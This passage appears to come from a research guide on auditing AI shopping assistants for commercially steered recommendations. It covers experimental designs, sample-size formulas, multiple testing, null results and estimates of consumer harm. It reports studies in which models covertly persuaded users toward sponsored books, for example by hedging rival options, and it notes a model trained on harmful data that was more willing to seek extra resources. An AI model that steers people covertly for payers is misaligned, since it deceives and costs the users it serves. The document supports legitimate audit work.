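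Even a jump on the day a partnership starts can have an innocent explanation, because partnerships often give the assistant better data as well as paying its operator a commission. Suppose the hotel chain's share rises from 10% to 16% on 1 June, when the commission starts and the assistant also begins receiving the chain's live prices and room availability. The assistant may recommend the chain more often because it can now confirm that a room is free.

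To separate the effect of the commission from the effect of the data, the auditor can look for a partner that supplies live data without paying commission. If its share also rises by 6 points, the data could explain the whole increase. A later change in the commission rate would be a better test, because the data would stay the same. If the chain doubles its commission in September and its share rises again, better data can't easily explain the second rise. The end of a partnership provides a similar test if the assistant keeps its access to the data.

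### The auditor as advertiser

An auditor who buys the advertising can decide when the incentive starts and which products it covers. OpenAI opened a self-service advertising platform on 5 May 2026, according to Robinson, and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. SE Ranking's own campaigns brought 1,263 clicks and more than 97,000 ad views in about two weeks. At a maximum of $3 to $5 per click, that many clicks would cost at most about $3,800 to $6,300.

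The auditor could recruit 20 small manufacturers whose products ChatGPT already recommends occasionally, and advertise ten of the products chosen at random. Because the choice is random, the advertised products shouldn't differ systematically from the others in fame or quality. If the advertised products' average share of recommendations rises from 6% to 9%, while the others' rises from 6% to 7%, the estimated effect of advertising is 2 percentage points. The products should come from different categories. Otherwise, an advertised product could take recommendations away from an unadvertised one, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect.

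The auditor should ask a fixed set of questions and compare all the answers, whether or not the ad appeared below them. Comparing only answers that came with the ad against answers that didn't can mislead, because OpenAI's system decides where the ads appear. An ad for running shoes is more likely to appear when someone asks about marathons, and answers about marathons recommend running shoes more often anyway.

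In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) measured how much a delivery system can distort a test. On Meta, women's share of views was 1.39 points higher for an ad with text aimed at women than for an ordinary ad. In a third version, Meta's system received the signal that the ad was aimed at women, but users saw the ordinary ad. This signal alone raised women's share by 2.07 points, so the visible text must have lowered it by 0.68. A simple comparison of the first two ads would have attributed the increase to the text, when it came from Meta's choice of audience.

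In an audit of ChatGPT, the auditor also has to confirm that the ads ran, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee delivery. Two of SE Ranking's eight ad groups received around half of the views, and some received very few. The auditor should keep a product in the advertised group even if its ads got few views, since dropping it would undo the random choice. People who click on the ads may also write reviews or posts that ChatGPT later finds, and running each campaign for only a few weeks limits this problem.

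The biggest limitation is that the test advertiser is small. An operator might favour only advertisers that spend millions. If a $5,000 campaign for a small hotel leaves the answers unchanged, that is weak evidence about how ChatGPT treats Booking.com, which accounted for 62.57% of the travel ads in Deda's sample.

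## How many conversations an audit needs, and what a null result shows

Most of the tests described so far produce two percentages, such as how often an assistant names a paying firm's headphones with the incentive off and with it on. These two conditions are called arms. Because assistants change their picks from one conversation to the next, the percentages will usually differ a little even if nobody is steering the picks. The auditor needs enough answers to tell a real shift from this variation, and should work out how many before collecting any.

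### The sample size for the headphone example

Suppose the assistant names paying firms' headphones in 20% of conversations without the incentive, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no shift (the 5% level), and should detect a real rise to 25% at least 80% of the time (80% power). The number of answers needed in each arm is

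n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.8416 from the 80% power. With these numbers,

n = (1.1575 + 0.4961)² ÷ 0.0025 = 1,094.

| Shift to detect | Answers in each arm |
|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | 6,510 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,094 |
| 20% to 30% | 294 |

The shift is squared in the formula, so detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. The number needed also depends on the starting share. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes 1,565 answers per arm, while detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes only 435. Coding errors that shrink the apparent shift from 5 points to 4.5, as in the earlier example, raise the requirement from 1,094 to about 1,460.

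### Why repeats of one query count for less

The formula assumes every answer is independent. If the auditor asks "best headphones for the gym?" three times, the answers aren't independent, because the wording may suit a paying firm's pair every time. The within-query correlation, ρ, measures how alike such answers are. It is 0 if repeats are no more alike than answers to different queries, and 1 if they are always identical. At ρ = 0.5, an assistant that has named a paying firm's pair once has a 60% chance of doing so again for the same query, compared with 20% for a different query.

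Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a treatment on whole hospitals. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a plan for a study in Yemen, uses the formula above and gets 93 nurses per arm. Nurses at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so the researchers raised the number to 163. They multiplied it by the "design effect", which Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give as

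1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people in each group or, in an audit, the number of repeats of each query. With three repeats and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The auditor needs about 2,188 answers in each arm instead of 1,094, or about 730 distinct queries asked three times each.

Ignoring the correlation makes an audit look more precise than it is. Treating those 2,188 answers as independent would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17%. Stopping at 1,094 answers, from 365 queries, would leave only about an even chance of detecting the 5-point shift. Uncertainty can be understated even more when many questions concern the same passage, as in one reading test where Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

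The remedy is to treat the query as the unit of analysis. The auditor can compare the share of favoured picks across queries, or estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole queries, keeping all repeats of a query together.

### New queries or more repeats

A new query always adds at least as much information as another repeat. The table shows the sample sizes needed to detect the 5-point shift at ρ = 0.5.

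| Repeats of each query | Distinct queries per arm | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,094 | 1,094 |
| 3 | 730 | 2,190 |
| 10 | 602 | 6,020 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the auditor would need 547 queries per arm, because repeats can't average out the differences between queries. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed number of requests on a multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from adding new questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out.

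Repeats make sense when good queries are scarce or expensive. If finding and checking a query costs c times as much as collecting one answer, the cheapest number of repeats is about

√(c × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, running each query three times is best if a new query costs nine times as much as an answer. If the auditor already has thousands of suitable queries, running each one once is better.

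The value of ρ depends on how varied the queries are. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed how many brands three models named when asked 250 different questions five times each. Differences between model-question combinations accounted for 84% of the variation, so repeats added little. When Gemini was asked five versions of one gift question, differences between the versions accounted for only 7%. These figures describe the number of brands named, not which one the assistant picked, so an auditor should estimate ρ from a pilot, perhaps 50 queries asked five times each. The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data.

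*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) recommends at least seven runs per prompt per day for companies that track their brands in AI answers. Those companies need repeats because they want to measure how often a brand appears in answers to particular prompts.

An auditor has to decide whether the findings should cover a fixed list of queries or a wider population of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between a system's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on all similar questions. If a regulator cares only about the 50 most common hotel requests, the auditor can ask those 50 repeatedly, and differences between queries add no uncertainty to the average. To support a claim about hotel requests in general, the auditor needs many queries, chosen to represent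 what people ask.

### Asking the same queries in both arms

So far, each arm has had its own queries. If the auditor asks the same queries in both arms, a query that suits a paying firm's headphones raises the share in both, and most of its effect cancels in the subtraction. The design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη,

where η is the correlation between answers to the same query in different arms. If η is also 0.5, three repeats give 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The auditor needs about 547 answers in each arm, from 183 queries asked in both. With separate queries, the same test would take 2,188 answers per arm and 1,460 queries in total.

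*Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) explains that η can range from zero to ρ, and at zero the pairing doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. The two are equal only if the incentive shifts every query about equally. Steering that affects only some queries lowers η. At η = 0.4, the auditor needs 292 queries instead of 183.

The saving also depends on calculating the difference for each query and then averaging those differences. When each arm has one answer per query, the exact McNemar test can be used for this paired analysis. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared models on a test of 164 programming problems. Two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when Wang ignored the pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaged repeats.

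### Testing many categories

An audit of 20 product categories has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If nobody steers anything and the auditor tests each category at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Suppose the p-values are 0.001 for hotels, 0.004 for insurance, 0.006 for headphones, 0.030 for laptops, and above 0.05 for the other 16 categories. Without a correction, the first four categories would look steered.

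Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 = 0.0026, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Hotels pass and insurance fails, so the auditor reports only hotels. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the second with 0.0050, the third with 0.0075 and the fourth with 0.0100. Hotels, insurance and headphones pass. This method allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to 5% of flagged categories on average. Holm's method is better for a public accusation, and Benjamini-Hochberg for deciding which categories to investigate further.

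Either correction makes steering harder to detect. To detect a 5-point shift at a threshold of 0.0025, the auditor needs 2,083 independent answers per arm in a category instead of 1,094.

Averaging all the categories into a single test avoids the problem but can hide steering in the few that pay best. Suppose the favoured share rises from 20% to 40% for hotels and insurance, where commissions are high, and stays at 20% in the other 18 categories. The overall share rises only to 22%. With 1,094 independent answers per arm spread evenly over the 20 categories, the auditor has about a 21% chance of detecting this rise. Testing hotels alone would give an 80% chance with 82 answers per arm.

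The best protection is to name a few categories in advance, based on where the operator earns most, and test those separately. The auditor can still explore the rest, but should confirm anything suspicious with fresh queries. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this kind of confirmation while studying how training on harmful medical advice changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move, but two kinds shifted clearly. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and tested again. On questions about whether the model would seek extra resources for itself, the share of acceptable answers fell by 12 points, compared with 18 in the preliminary test. Some shrinkage is normal, because an effect that stands out among many is usually partly due to chance.

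### When the assistant changes during the audit

Operators can replace a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In Kaplan's own tests, even an unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions.

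If an auditor finishes one arm before starting the other, an update in between can look exactly like steering. Interleaving the arms, by sending requests from both in random order every hour, exposes both to the update. (An auditor can't interleave when an incentive starts everywhere on one date, and has to rely on comparison firms or countries instead.)

An update can also change the steering, and interleaving doesn't solve this. If the steering is zero in the first week and 10 points in the second, the audit will find an average of 5 points, which is wrong for both weeks. To find out when the assistant changed, the auditor can repeat a fixed set of anchor queries every day. These should be about products that no one pays to promote, so that commissions don't affect the answers.

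A small set of anchor queries will reveal only large changes. Suppose there are 20 queries, each asked five times a day, with one well-known brand getting 20% of the picks and ρ at 0.5. The brand's share has to change by about 11 points between two days for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the week before a suspected update with the week after lowers this to about 4 points.

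A change in an individual answer is weak evidence that the assistant was updated. Schulte and colleagues asked four assistants 32 questions through their websites over about 45 days. The sources cited on consecutive days overlapped by 0.34 to 0.42 on average, depending on the topic. The overlap was about the same, 0.32 to 0.43, between runs within 24 hours of each other, so most of the daily change was random.

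### What a null result shows

Suppose an auditor looks for answers that recommend a paying chain's hotel when a better and cheaper one is available, and finds none in 300 independent answers. The assistant might still do this 1% of the time, because the chance of seeing no cases would then be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

An auditor who finds no cases in 300 independent answers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers. If the 300 answers came from 100 queries asked three times each, with a design effect of 2, they count as about 150 independent answers and the limit rises to roughly 2%. On a service that handles a million hotel requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 bad recommendations daily.

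When the audit compares two shares, "no significant difference" means only that chance could explain the gap. To show that any steering is small, the auditor has to state a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and run an equivalence test. The auditor usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% because each side of the margin is tested separately at the 5% level.

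The table shows what three audits could report with a 5-point margin, assuming independent answers.

| Answers per arm | Share without and with the incentive | 90% interval for the shift, in points | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% and 22% | −3.5 to +7.5 | No shift detected, but one of more than 5 points remains possible |
| 3,000 | 20% and 21% | −0.7 to +2.7 | Any shift is smaller than 5 points |
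| 6,000 | 20% and 22% | +0.8 to +3.2 | There is a shift, and it is smaller than 5 points |

If there is no steering, an audit needs about 1,100 independent answers per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that any shift is under 5 points. Detecting a 5-point shift takes almost the same number, so an audit planned for one purpose can usually serve the other. The auditor still has to justify the 5-point margin, because a shift of that size might be minor for a $20 pair of headphones but serious for life insurance.

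A null result applies only to the conditions the auditor tested. Kaplan trained one model on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful. When it reasoned before answering, it behaved indistinguishably from a model trained on good advice alone on the questions about extra resources, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4 points. With reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. An assistant that sometimes answers quickly and sometimes reasons at length could pass an audit in one mode and fail it in the other. *Testing discrimination in practice* similarly notes that a study may find no discrimination because its design was poor or because the discrimination appears only in some contexts.

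The auditor can at least show that the method detects an effect when one is present. Kaplan did this by training models on known amounts of harmful data. An auditor could instruct a model to favour one firm's headphones in a sandbox, then code and analyse its answers in the same way as the deployed assistant's. If the analysis misses this steering, a null result from the deployed assistant is very weak evidence that it doesn't steer users.

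### What an audit costs

The estimates below assume a 20% starting share, 80% power, three repeats of each query and ρ = 0.5. When both arms use the same queries, they also assume η = 0.4. One collection computer sends 50 requests an hour for eight hours, or 400 a day. Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves the same hourly limit on chatbot websites.

| Audit | Different queries in each arm | Same queries in both arms |
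|---|---|---|
| Small: a 10-point shift in one category | 1,176 requests, 3 days | 474 requests, 2 days |
| Medium: a 5-point shift in one category | 4,380 requests, 11 days | 1,752 requests, 5 days |
| Large: a 5-point shift in any of 20 categories, corrected for multiple testing | 166,680 requests, 417 days | 66,720 requests, 167 days |

With ten computers, the large audit with shared queries would take 17 days. It would be nearly twice as large as the 37,000-run audit in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026). An auditor who tested only the three most profitable categories would need fewer than 10,000 requests. The smaller audits could finish within a week, but it is safer to spread them over at least two weeks in case one is unusual.

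Sending the requests is cheap if an API is sufficient. Żatuchin assumes half a cent per call for older models, which would put the large audit at about $330. Sending them through a website costs more because simulated accounts often need separate hardware and phone verification, and making their activity realistic takes time (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023, *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest*). People also have to check some of the coding. At two minutes per answer, labelling 400 answers by hand takes about 13 hours. The table excludes this work, the pilot, the anchor queries, failed requests and any advertising the auditor buys.

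## Measuring what a steered recommendation does to people

An audit with enough conversations can show that an assistant recommends paying firms' headphones 25% of the time instead of 20%. That shift changes what people buy only if some of them follow the advice, and it harms them only if the product they end up with is worse or more expensive than the one they would otherwise have bought. The auditor can't tell from the assistant's answers whether people follow the advice or are harmed by it, so the auditor also needs evidence about people.

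A steered answer usually replaces advice to buy something else. The share of people who follow it is therefore best defined as a difference,

f = P(buys X | the assistant recommends X) − P(buys X | the assistant recommends Y),

where X is a favoured product and Y is the one an unsteered assistant would have named. Someone who would have bought X anyway doesn't count. No study has measured f for a deployed assistant, but several have measured something close to it.

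### Defaults and nudges

The oldest evidence comes from research on choice architecture, the way options are presented to people. Its best-known tool is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out choice, where the option was already selected, with an opt-in choice, where people had to select it themselves.

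The average effect of a default was 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two went in the opposite direction. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions than on others, and when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

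Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. *The effectiveness of nudging*, by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, pooled studies of many kinds and reported an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that journals had published too few of the disappointing results. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The average for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, so it was unclear whether these nudges work on average. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection for missing studies and found, if anything, too few large effects, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

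An average near zero also doesn't mean that every nudge fails. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that Maier and colleagues' method assumes the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half of the true effects must be negative, so 91% of the published estimates could be positive only if researchers hid negative ones. They may have, but the same pattern would appear if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the positive true effects average 0.26.

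Because of this dispute, an auditor can't rely on a general "nudge effect" and has to take the estimate from a situation that resembles the assistant. An agent that fills a cart and asks for approval comes close to setting a default, so the 27-point figure is a reasonable first guess for it, though probably too high if publication bias inflated the figure. A chatbot that names one pair of headphones sets no default, because a user who does nothing buys nothing. But people do take its recommendation as advice, as they do with the defaults that have stronger effects.

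### Epstein's experiments on rankings and single answers

Robert Epstein's experiments come closer to testing a single-option answer, although they concern voting. In 2015, Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that search results ranked in favour of one candidate could shift undecided voters towards that candidate. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), Epstein, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of giving people one answer instead of a list.

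The researchers recruited Americans who knew almost nothing about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Participants read short neutral biographies, said how they would vote, received biased information and voted again. The researchers measured the increase in the favoured candidate's votes as a percentage of that candidate's original votes. If the vote was evenly split at first, a shift of 40% therefore means that 20 people in 100, not 40, changed their minds, taking the candidate from 50 votes to 70.

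| What participants saw or heard | Shift | Votes for the favoured candidate, starting from 50 in 100 | Reported noticing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased search results | 44.1% | 72 | 19.7% |
| Biased answer box above balanced results | 38.6% | 69 | 19.3% |
| One biased spoken answer | 43.8% | 72 | 4.9% |
| Six biased spoken answers | 65.8% | 83 | 40.7% |

One spoken answer from a simulated Alexa moved about as many votes as a biased results page that people could explore for up to 15 minutes. If an answer favouring the other candidate works equally well, reversing the answer would cut the first candidate's share from 72% to 28%, a 44-point gap that is the counterpart of f.

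Several features of the experiment probably made the gap larger than it would be for headphones. The participants had no existing opinions of the candidates, and their votes had no consequences for them. The answers also gave them a reason to prefer one candidate. One group of Americans read that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while his opponent, Bill Shorten, wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group read the same sentence with the names swapped. The result therefore applies best to unfamiliar products that an assistant compares in a sentence or two, and less well to brands that shoppers already know.

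Epstein and colleagues also found an easy way to hide the bias. Among people who asked four questions, 23.5% noticed bias when all the answers favoured one candidate, but only 5.1% did when the second answer favoured the opponent. The shift was 59% in both cases. Users would find it similarly hard to notice bias in an assistant that occasionally recommends a rival's product.

### From two products to a catalogue of books

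*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test with a shopping assistant, which was small and simple. Participants discussed two products with an assistant built on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical purchase. The researchers told the assistant to steer each person subtly towards one of the products, without lying, and varied which one. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. This share is almost exactly f as defined above, except that the assistant also argued for the product it named. The steering worked even on people who noticed it, though less strongly.

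*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) made the test much more realistic. Its 2,012 participants, all regular ebook readers in the United States, chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used a search page. The others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant showed five suggestions for each search in a carousel.

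For each participant, the researchers chose one book in five at random to be "sponsored". Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and people who ignored sponsorship would have picked one about 20% of the time. An auditor of a real shop can't get as clean a baseline.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
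|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Listed them first on each page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | Put them first in the carousel, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Told the model to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | Added a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | Told the model to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

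The last column is an accuracy score. For each person who reported bias, it is the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted. Everyone else scored zero.

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference when the assistant only changed the order. Telling the model to persuade added 34 points. The five models did not differ significantly, so current models in general seem able to do this.

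The effect of labelling is uncertain. The sponsored share was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning. This difference was not statistically significant, but the published margins of error are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The labelled and hidden versions ran two weeks after the other three, so the comparison is between people recruited at different times. Even a 12-point drop would have left the sponsored share far above 20%.

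### Wording did more than placement

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues coded every book description in the persuasion conversations. In the version with neither labels nor concealment, the models described nearly all the sponsored books with superlatives or emotional language that they didn't use for the others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes far more often and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They rarely made outright false claims.

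Readers chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly and briefly. These tactics predicted the choice better than praise did. The models chose their own tactics in response to what each reader said, so the experiment doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. Readers who were easy to persuade may have prompted different language from the model. Still, an auditor who codes only praise for favoured products would miss how the assistant describes the alternatives, which may influence people more. The codebook should also record the number of words and caveats for each product, including the ones the assistant doesn't recommend.

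Placement had a weak effect in the experiment, but participants in the placement version could see all five books, with a description of each, and could swipe past the first. A single-option answer shows only one book, so the result doesn't establish that being the only option would also matter little to people. The experiment also didn't cover agents that choose on a person's behalf, which reacted strongly to position in the ACES experiments.

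Both chat versions put the sponsored books first, but persuasion more than doubled those books' share of choices. An audit that counted only which books came first would have missed this effect of the wording.

### Why complaints are a poor detector

A regulator may not be able to rely on users to notice steering and report it. In the hidden-persuasion version, only 14.6% of people thought the assistant was biased at all, although it had raised the sponsored books' share from 20% to 41%.

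False alarms are an even bigger problem. Salvi and colleagues' figures imply that about 12% of search-page users reported bias, as did about 10% of those who used the chat version without persuasion. (On the search page, for instance, those who reported bias scored 24.4% on average, which gives an overall score of 2.9% if 12% of users reported it.) Someone counting complaints would have seen roughly 15 per 100 users from the assistant that covertly steered people and 10 to 12 from the versions that barely influenced them. With a few hundred users, chance could easily hide that difference, and real users complain far less readily than study participants who are asked directly.

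Satisfaction scores are no better as a measure, because people in all the chat versions rated the experience more highly than people who used the search page, whether or not the assistant was persuading them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that could work personalised ads into its answers. The participants found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Even when the chatbot disclosed its advertising, 49% did not notice any.

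### What people do after an assistant names a brand

Salvi and colleagues' experiment required everyone to choose a book, but most people who get a recommendation at home buy nothing, at least not right away. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tried to measure what these people do instead. Both work at Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how brands perform in AI answers and so has a commercial interest in the result.

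The company runs a panel of volunteers who share the web pages they visit and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant named a brand, the researchers checked whether, over the next seven days, the person searched Google for it, visited its website or opened a page about it at an online retailer. They subtracted how often the same person had done so in three earlier weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer.

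The researchers first pooled all brand mentions, which gave a misleading result. Many mentions concerned brands that people already used, as in "your Netflix download". Visits to the named brands' websites began rising in the three days before the answer, so the answer could not have caused that part of the increase. The researchers therefore separated real recommendations from passing mentions and kept only people with no recorded contact with the brand in the previous week.

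| After a recommendation | Earlier weeks | Following week | Increase | Increase after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Visited its website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Opened a retailer's page about it | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

Brands in the same category that the answer didn't name serve as a control. Searches for them rose by only 0.6 points, so a general interest in running watches, for example, can't explain most of the increase for the recommended watch. The gap was smaller for retailers' pages, 0.8 points against 0.3, and the margins of error overlapped.

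The order in which an answer mentioned the brands made little difference to later searches. Recommending a brand was associated with an effect two to three times as large as that of only mentioning it. This is consistent with the book experiment, although the wording here was not randomly assigned.

Iannelli and Ai admit that something else may have caused both the recommendation and the search. For example, a friend may praise Garmin watches in the morning. The user then describes that kind of watch to ChatGPT, which recommends Garmin, and looks up the brand in the evening. There was still an increase when the assistant brought up the brand unprompted, though it was somewhat smaller (3.4 points for searches). This makes the explanation less likely, but only an experiment that randomly varied the recommendations could rule it out.

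Another of their checks kept only people with no contact with the brand for 28 days, and the effect on searches grew to 5.4 points. This check is weaker than it seems because those 28 days include all three of the earlier comparison weeks. The baseline therefore has to be zero, and anyone who happens to return to the brand counts towards the effect.

The study also recorded no purchases, and the company did not publish the size of the panel. The study is most useful to an auditor for showing how much smaller the effect was in the panel than in the experiments. In the experiments, steering changed the choices of 20 to 40 people in 100. In the panel, a recommendation led about one extra person in 100 to a retailer's page within a week. The true figure may be higher, because the panel misses purchases in physical shops and apps, and visits to retailers' pages whose addresses don't contain the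 brand name. But the gap exists mainly because the experiments included only people who were about to choose.

### From extra recommendations to harm

An auditor can combine the evidence about the assistant with the evidence about people:

harm per 100 sessions = extra steered recommendations × share who follow them × loss per person.

In the headphone example, payment raises the paying firms' share from 20% to 25%, which makes five extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. Assume that all the users are about to buy, that 30% of them follow the advice, and that the paying firm's pair costs $20 more than an equally good one. The harm is

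5 × 0.30 × $20 = $30

per 100 sessions, or 30 cents each. On a service with a million such sessions a month, users would lose $300,000 a month.

The first factor is the least uncertain, because the auditor can estimate it more precisely by collecting more answers. With 3,000 independent answers in each arm, the 95% interval for a 5-point shift runs from about 2.9 to 7.1 points, which puts the harm between $17 and $43.

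The share of people who follow the recommendation is much less certain and depends on which sessions the auditor counts. If only one session in ten ends in a purchase, the 30% becomes 3% and the harm falls from $30 to $3. The auditor therefore has to count steered recommendations and measure how often people follow them in the same kind of session. Multiplying a count from all users by a rate from an experiment in which everyone had to choose is a mistake.

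Models can't replace people in these measurements, which is another reason to distrust figures from TourMart's simulated travellers. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight leading models' judgments of where an ad should go in an answer with those of human readers. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their judgments when the order of the two versions being compared was swapped, and the models' preferences differed systematically from people's.

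Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total, because the people an assistant steers most may be the ones who trust it most. Suppose half of the users are novices. They get eight extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, follow 50% of them and lose $30 each time. Experienced users get two, follow 10% and lose $10. The averages are five recommendations, 30% and $20, as before. But in 100 sessions, the 50 novices lose

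4 × 0.50 × $30 = $60,

and the 50 experienced users lose $1. The total is $61, about twice the $30 that the averages give. Auditors should calculate the harm for each kind of user separately before adding it up.

If only the wording changes, the first factor is zero, so the auditor has to replace the first two factors with a measured change in purchases, such as the 34 extra sponsored choices per 100 people in the book experiment.

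The loss per person is the least understood factor. Participants in Werner and colleagues' study made hypothetical purchases, and the brand-mention panel recorded no purchases. The Alexa survey measured how often people preferred the product that Alexa did not select, but not how much better they thought it was.

Salvi and colleagues came closest, by offering participants $1 instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions and hardly at all on the search page. They conclude that the assistant had created real conviction. The result doesn't show that steering is harmless, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest.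 Outside the study, a firm may pay for recommendations because its product is hard to sell on its merits.

In a better test of the loss, researchers would sponsor products that independent testers rate lower, or that cost more for the same quality. They would also offer different people different sums of money, since a single offer of $1 shows only whether someone values the product above or below $1. If people whom the assistant steered would give up their headphones for $40 on average, and people it didn't steer would want $55, the average loss is $15 per person, provided both groups paid the same price. The researchers should make the offer after a month of use, so that people's experience with the headphones has time to outweigh the sales pitch.

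## What outside auditors cannot see, and what legal access adds

An audit may find that an assistant recommends two firms' headphones more often when those firms pay, and a study of buyers may find that people lose money by following the advice. The operator can still dispute both findings, because only it has records of which products the assistant considered, what its instructions were, and which firms paid and how much.

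### Facts that the answers don't reveal

Without the candidate set, the auditor can't be sure how often an unbiased assistant would have recommended the paying firms' products. Suppose the two paying firms' headphones get 35% of the recommendations. If the assistant considered ten pairs each time, choosing at random would have produced those two 20% of the time. If its search tool found only four pairs, including those two, the figure would have been 50%. So 35% could be above or below the unbiased rate, depending on how many pairs the assistant considered. The 50% baseline may also be wrong, because payment may have helped the two pairs get into the group of four.

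The operator's instructions are just as hard to establish. An auditor can ask the assistant to repeat them, but can't check whether the reply is accurate or complete. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders also can't test the parts of a system separately, such as a filter that edits answers before users see them. Because the number of possible requests is practically unlimited, an audit can miss a rule that applies only to a few of them. If an operator favours a hotel chain only when the user mentions a honeymoon, an auditor who never mentions one won't discover the rule.

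The commission table lists what each firm pays. Press releases may show that a hotel chain pays commission, but they seldom give the rate. Without the rates, an auditor may group a chain that pays 15% with one that pays 3%, and so average a strong effect with a weak one. Firms that pay secretly end up in the comparison group and make steering look smaller than it is.

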